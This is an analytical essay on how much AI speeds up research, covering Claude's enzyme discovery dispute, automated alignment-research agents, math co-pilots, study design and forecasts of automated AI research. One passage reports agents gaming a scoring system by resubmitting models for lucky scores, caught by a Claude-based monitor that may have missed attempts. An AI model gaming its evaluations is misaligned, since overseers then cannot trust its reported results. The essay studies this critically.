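Anthropic gave AI more freedom to choose in its enzyme search. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the finding "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, Claude was told to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). About 950 agents looked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote a report on each.

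One AI agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of short DNA repeats next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists made the system, now called ART, in their laboratory and confirmed that it produces short pieces of RNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, and that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

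ART's function is still unknown, so the Financial Express headline overstates the finding. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery, and ART is a good example. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and Anthropic says only that Claude appears to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

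Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether Claude discovered an enzyme system by its own reasoning or partly by drawing on his team's work. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article reprinted by The Irish Times, he says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the team had studied the system for four years, had regularly used Anthropic's models for three, and hadn't yet published its work.

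Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records. Most of this is compatible with Mestre's account, since unpublished work wouldn't appear in a search of the literature. The two sides disagree about whether the Copenhagen team's information reached the model. An independent auditor could look for that information in the training data if given access, which outsiders don't have.

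If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same system independently, which is common in science and would still be an impressive result for Claude. But comparing the agents' 21 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be misleading, because the agents only had to notice the system, while the team was trying to understand it.

The dispute also shows a drawback of working with AI that can't be measured in hours of work. Scientists who fear losing credit for unpublished results may stop sharing them with an AI system, even if the company never uses the results, and the team then loses the benefit of what only those scientists know.

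### AI generates, a machine checks and people interpret

Some projects can replace the laboratory with an automatic test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see the scores and one another's work, but not the test questions.

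The leading methods also reduced each of the ten behaviours on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents cost much less than the researchers. Each agent used about $4 of AI an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. The researchers earned $150 an hour, and there were about four human ideas for each behaviour, so a full eight hours on each idea would cost about $5,000. The $130 leaves out the computing power for training, and neither figure includes the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

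But the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents scored about 150 methods for each behaviour. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, a problem the researchers would have seen in one trial run.

The side that tries more methods is also more likely to get a high score by luck. Suppose every method is equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 150 methods will then score about 5 points too high on average, and the best of four about 2 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

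This arrangement needs few human hours during the search, but many before and after it. Beforehand, people have to choose benchmarks that capture what they care about. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Afterwards, people have to interpret the results. The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper, and spending ten minutes on each paper would take 267 hours.

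Agents can also exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported method. However, the monitor was also Claude and may have missed some attempts, and the agents made little effort to avoid detection. The same arrangement is safer for formal proofs in Lean, because the checker gives the same result each time it checks the same proof.

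An early test came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison covers only the ten behaviours the agents were working on.

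### People direct and AI executes

Mathematicians often know roughly how they want to attack a problem but face a lot of detailed work. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, present a workspace where AI agents help with ideas, literature searches, computation and proofs. They report that in early tests it helped researchers solve open problems, find new directions and uncover references they had overlooked. It also scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, a record in May 2026. But that score measures how well the system solves problems it is given, not how much more a mathematician achieves with it.

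*MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a similar system with a clearer division of work. A mathematician states a proposition, and agents suggest strategies for proving it. The mathematician edits, merges or discards these and chooses one to develop. The mathematician and the agents then share an editable plan of the proof, and the mathematician can ask an agent to try to prove any claim in it.

This gives people the most control, but it also takes their attention throughout the project. If a plan has 40 claims and each needs 15 minutes of the mathematician's time, the mathematician spends ten hours on it, even if the agents prove everything at once. If the chosen strategy is wrong, the agents may still fill in many details of a proof that can't succeed.

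Human direction may also add nothing. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs of their agents one human idea each to start from, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This is the closest any of these projects came to a controlled test of the human contribution, and it suggests that one opening idea from an experienced researcher adds little when agents can quickly score their own attempts.

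It provides much less evidence about a person who stays involved, because the agents could drop the human idea after a fair try and nobody corrected them as they worked. Human direction probably matters more where no score exists, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents gave up on reasonable ideas too early.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nearly all these accounts come from the people who built the AI systems, and projects that find nothing are less likely to become papers. Suppose 40 laboratories each use AI to choose five drugs for a disease, and one drug in ten would look promising in cells no matter how it was chosen. About 16 of the laboratories would have at least one success by luck. If only those 16 published their results, readers might conclude that the AI was good at choosing drugs.

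A better study would compare four sets of candidate drugs for one disease, all drawn from the same list: one chosen by experts, one by an AI system, one that experts selected from the AI's suggestions, and one chosen at random. An independent laboratory would test them all without knowing which set each drug came from, and publish every result. The random set would show how often drugs on the list succeed without any selection. Comparing the two AI sets would show what the experts' selection adds, which the leukaemia project couldn't show.

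The study would also have to be much larger than these projects. If 20% of the experts' candidates and 40% of the AI's would succeed, detecting the difference reliably would take about 80 candidates from each, or 320 for all four sets. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs. Several experts would have to take part, since a single expert might have unusually good or bad judgement. Before the tests, other specialists could rate how strongly the literature already pointed to each drug, to separate new ideas from familiar ones.

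Even this wouldn't measure speed. For that, researchers would have to randomly assign whole projects to teams with and without AI, give them the same laboratory budget, and count all the human hours, including time spent checking. Each project would provide only one observation, so such a study would be very expensive in biology. Starting with mathematics would be cheaper. A mathematician could take ten small open problems and use an AI system on a random five, much as METR did with programmers' tasks.

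## What the bottlenecks imply for forecasts of faster research

Until somebody runs trials like that, forecasters have to start from speed-ups on single tasks and guess how much of a whole project those speed-ups affect. Forecasts based on similar evidence can differ by a factor of ten because forecasters treat the slow stages differently.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

Hebenstreit and colleagues set out their assumptions for biomedicine in full. They searched studies from the five years up to March 2025 and found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications. They used the lower figures to estimate that AI systems of that time could make all nine research tasks about twice as fast. They then used the higher figures to set limits on how much future systems could speed up each task, at 25 times for running experiments, the only physical task, and 100 times for the eight cognitive tasks.

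They then applied these figures to a hypothetical 36-month project, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes that nothing can speed up. The first four rows of the table are theirs, and each of the last two rows changes one assumption in the fourth row.

| Assumption | Length in months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
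| Everything except the waiting goes twice as fast | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Laboratory work 25 times as fast, cognitive work unchanged | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast, laboratory work unchanged | 12.2 | 3 |
| Both at the highest speed | 3.6 | 10 |
| Both, but permission and publication still take nine months | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Both, but nine of the 12 laboratory months are waiting | 9.4 | 3.8 |

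The tenfold figure depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Ethics approval and publication count as cognitive tasks, so the calculation makes committees and journals 100 times as fast too. At present, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a preprint waits an average of 199 days for publication. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. If these stages kept their present speed, most of the gain would disappear. (Publication delays matter less when other scientists can use the preprint.)

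The tenfold figure could also be too low, because Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI replaces some experiments with simulations or chooses experiments so well that a project needs fewer.

The evidence for the highest speed-ups is thin. One example compares the eight minutes an AI system took to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours human editors say they need. Another compares an AI agent's five minutes on a gene analysis with the 10 to 12 hours two facilities quote for the job. A third is an anecdote about a doctoral student who repeated years of earlier work in a week on a robotic platform. Repeating work must be easier when someone already knows which experiments work.

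A company that runs experiments for remote customers says it produces data 90 times as fast, in 24 hours instead of three months. But by its own figures, its customers' time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one. This shows how a very large speed-up in one task can lead to a modest one for the whole project.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how plausible the highest speed-ups would have been for projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought the highest speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses and about running experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork, and half thought a hundredfold speed-up in preparing manuscripts was plausible. Six of the eight considered the scientific community's ability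 to absorb new tools a major or crucial limit. Eight people can't represent a whole field, and AI systems were much weaker when they answered, but they knew how long each part of their own projects had taken.

### Is talent or attention scarce?

Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is the best-known argument that AI could make biology advance about ten times as fast. Amodei says that if intelligence were plentiful, the remaining limits on progress would include the speed of cells, animals and machines, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow AI at first, but thinks it will get around many of them, for example by inventing better ways to measure things.

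He is optimistic about biology because a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, make a great deal of later work possible, and many of them come from a small number of very good scientists. If a shortage of talent limits such discoveries, AI could multiply them, and biology might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) mentions this forecast alongside one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and expects a "golden era" of discovery in the next ten years.

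Amodei also expects better drugs to shorten trials, which is partly right. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. That would shorten recruitment but not the wait for late outcomes. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how trials may instead take longer if AI gets better at tailoring treatments to small groups of patients, because each trial will have fewer suitable people to recruit.

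Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when very capable AI arrives. His more recent proposals to slow AI development would therefore postpone the progress he predicted, but they don't contradict his reasons for expecting it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could slow science down. Their AI Snake Oil essay collects five kinds of evidence that progress has stalled even as the number of papers has grown rapidly. About 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, for example, compared with 50% in 2015. They suggest that the growth in papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so when there are more papers, scientists concentrate on well-known work and overlook unusual ideas. If so, AI that helps everyone write more papers would make the problem worse.

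They also expect more errors. Even before generative AI, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. A model can also predict well while its users believe a false theory, as when astronomers calculated the planets' paths with the Earth at the centre.

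Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for errors is stronger than their evidence that too many papers slow science. Progress per paper would also fall if discoveries got harder to make. They doubt this explanation because new tools and new fields keep providing easier questions, but their argument doesn't rule it out. The Nobel figures may partly reflect committees now taking longer to recognise important work.

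They acknowledge in their essay that one of the five findings, that a falling share of papers changes the direction of a field, is disputed. When a reader pointed to a paper attributing this result to a plotting error, they replied on their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that they found the original researchers' answer to critics broadly convincing, but that the finding "should definitely be treated as preliminary". They said this was why they had presented five kinds of evidence, and they stood by their conclusion.

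Amodei's forecast holds only if talent is the scarce resource, and Kapoor and Narayanan's only if other scientists' attention is. Both could be right about different fields. A new drug can help patients even if few people read the paper about it, but a new theory can't contribute much until other scientists read it.

### Can software progress outrun hardware?

A similar debate in AI research is about whether better algorithms can keep progress accelerating when the supply of chips can't keep up. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If the stock of chips stopped growing, effective compute would only triple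 each year. To maintain tenfold growth, researchers would have to make about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress, at the current rate, every year.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for Forethought in 2025 that this might happen once AI systems do the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. The outcome depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and the amount of research AI does grows in proportion to efficiency.

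| Return to research | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 3.1 years |

A small disagreement about this number therefore leads to very different forecasts, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1 is right at the boundary. The calculation also assumes that more AI researchers are useful without more experiments. Eth and Davidson think AI could partly work around the need for more experiments. Genewein and colleagues say that such growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when this would happen for AI research.

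Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who used to work at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that automating research would not be enough, because AI also improves when companies use more computing power and collect data on the work they want it to do. An AI researcher can't work out by reasoning how a particular firm's accountants handle an odd invoice. Someone has to put AI to work there and see what goes wrong. Progress would therefore depend on how quickly the wider economy builds chips and adopts AI.

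AI researchers disagree about this too. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but their employers need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards scepticism.

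OpenAI has since published a rough measure of what its researchers find scarce. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports that the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. Staff said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, which fits the view that computing power is the tighter limit, but the questions were hypothetical.

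### Forecasts with dates

Several recent forecasts fall around 2028, but they concern different events. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is a company target rather than an estimate of what is likely. OpenAI also says its reports on research acceleration don't mean it intends to pursue fully automated self-improvement, so people would presumably still set the direction.

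Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a bolder forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical ideas. For example, when mathematicians directed an AI system at about 700 open problems, it produced 13 solutions, of which they found one interesting. But he thinks engineering drives most AI progress, and AI is improving quickly at engineering. On a test of reproducing published results, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months.

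The research Clark forecasts therefore needs little human direction but plenty of experiments, since the engineering he describes depends on ever larger experiments. His evidence also includes a harder test, in which AI systems adapt small language models to particular tasks. The best systems scored 25 to 28%, about half the 51% that human teams had reached.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group says its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again by August.

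One of its methods is simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo guesses that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, so the extra speed is 1 times their speed without AI. He thinks this extra speed doubles every five months and has to reach 19, which would make programmers 20 times as fast as without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With his lower bound for the current speedup, 1.04 times, the date moves to spring 2030. With the original speedup and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it moves to late 2027.

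The doubling time is hard to estimate because it draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff. The earlier figure, a speed-up of 1.25, came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later figure of 4 is a different kind of average from another survey. The group also used revenue and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the assumptions for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

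In August, the group also changed how its model treats bottlenecks. The model now includes the time to train a new system before better software has any effect, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allows for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations, moving from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work takes at least six months. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, expects data shortages to cause a slight delay. All the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention and deliberate pauses like those of 2026.

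In a September 2026 paper covered by the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extending a trend from short tasks to long ones assumes that a three-month project is much like a three-hour task, only longer. This may be roughly true of programming, but a three-month laboratory project can be mostly waiting.

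### The November 2026 figures

OpenAI's latest report provides an early check on these forecasts. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents working without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, agents will complete 90% of the shorter tasks by about February 2028, just before OpenAI's target date. But a trend from two points is weak evidence, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Even with a 90% success rate, someone would still have to decide which tasks were worth doing.

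The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. If research requires all these tasks, the lowest success rates may matter most.

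Human direction may have started to matter slightly less. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they match the first change one would expect if AI were starting to help choose research directions.

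The report also shows that activity can grow much faster than progress. Agents worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index. Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. Progress is therefore about 17% faster at most, and the gap could be due to the different index versions and periods. The index may also lag, since models released in the autumn depend partly on research done before agent use surged.

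### Likely gains in six fields

Duraisamy suggests picturing a field's bottlenecks as a pie chart, with deep insight as one slice and routine work, such as cleaning data, as another. AI shrinks these two slices in every field, but what remains differs greatly between fields. The ranges below are rough judgements about whole projects over the next several years, not measurements.

| Field | What limits it when reasoning is cheap | Plausible speed-up | Sign that the limit is loosening |
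|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Understanding results and choosing problems | Ten times or more for precisely stated questions | Experts confirm and reuse results as fast as AI produces them |
| Software | Review, testing and decisions about what to release | 1.2 to 3 times | Useful releases grow as fast as the amount of code |
| AI development | Computing power, large training runs and research direction | 1.2 to 3 times | Capabilities rise faster for the same computing power |
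| Chemistry | Making and measuring substances | 2 to 10 times | Laboratories make a larger share of the substances AI proposes |
| Biology | Growth, animals and hands-on skill | 2 to 4 times | Each answer needs fewer rounds of experiments |
| Medicine | Recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes | 1.1 to 1.5 times per drug | More drugs succeed in phases 2 and 3 |

Mathematics has the largest range because a computer can check a proof, but proving ten times as many theorems wouldn't mean that mathematicians understood ten times as much. The upper figure for chemistry applies to searches with many settings, standard equipment and ingredients that are easy to buy. The range for biology is close to the first table's results for cases where some of the waiting remains.

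Medicine has the smallest gain per project, even if AI does very well in the early stages. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported reaching a drug candidate in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. If the whole path to approval used to take 12 years, saving four years would make it 1.5 times as fast. Medicine as a whole could gain more if fewer drugs failed.

AI development is the hardest to forecast. If the return to research is above 1 and experiments don't hold back progress, the upper figure of 3 could be far too low. To help settle this, researchers could measure how much capabilities improve when a company gets more agents but no more computing power, and how often agents' ideas still work when tested on large models.

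Forecasters could also track the backlog of untested hypotheses. It should keep growing if AI only makes ideas easier to generate, but shrink if laboratories are getting faster, even as the number of ideas rises. Faster laboratories should also bring down the cost of a test, as happened with DNA sequencing. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of reading a full human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while drug development has become more expensive.

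Tests of AI on laboratory work are a less direct sign of faster research. OpenAI's *Research* page lists one from November 2026 that measures how agents handle everyday wet-lab science. A rising score would suggest that AI can help with more of the practical work, but a laboratory would still have to show that its projects finish sooner.
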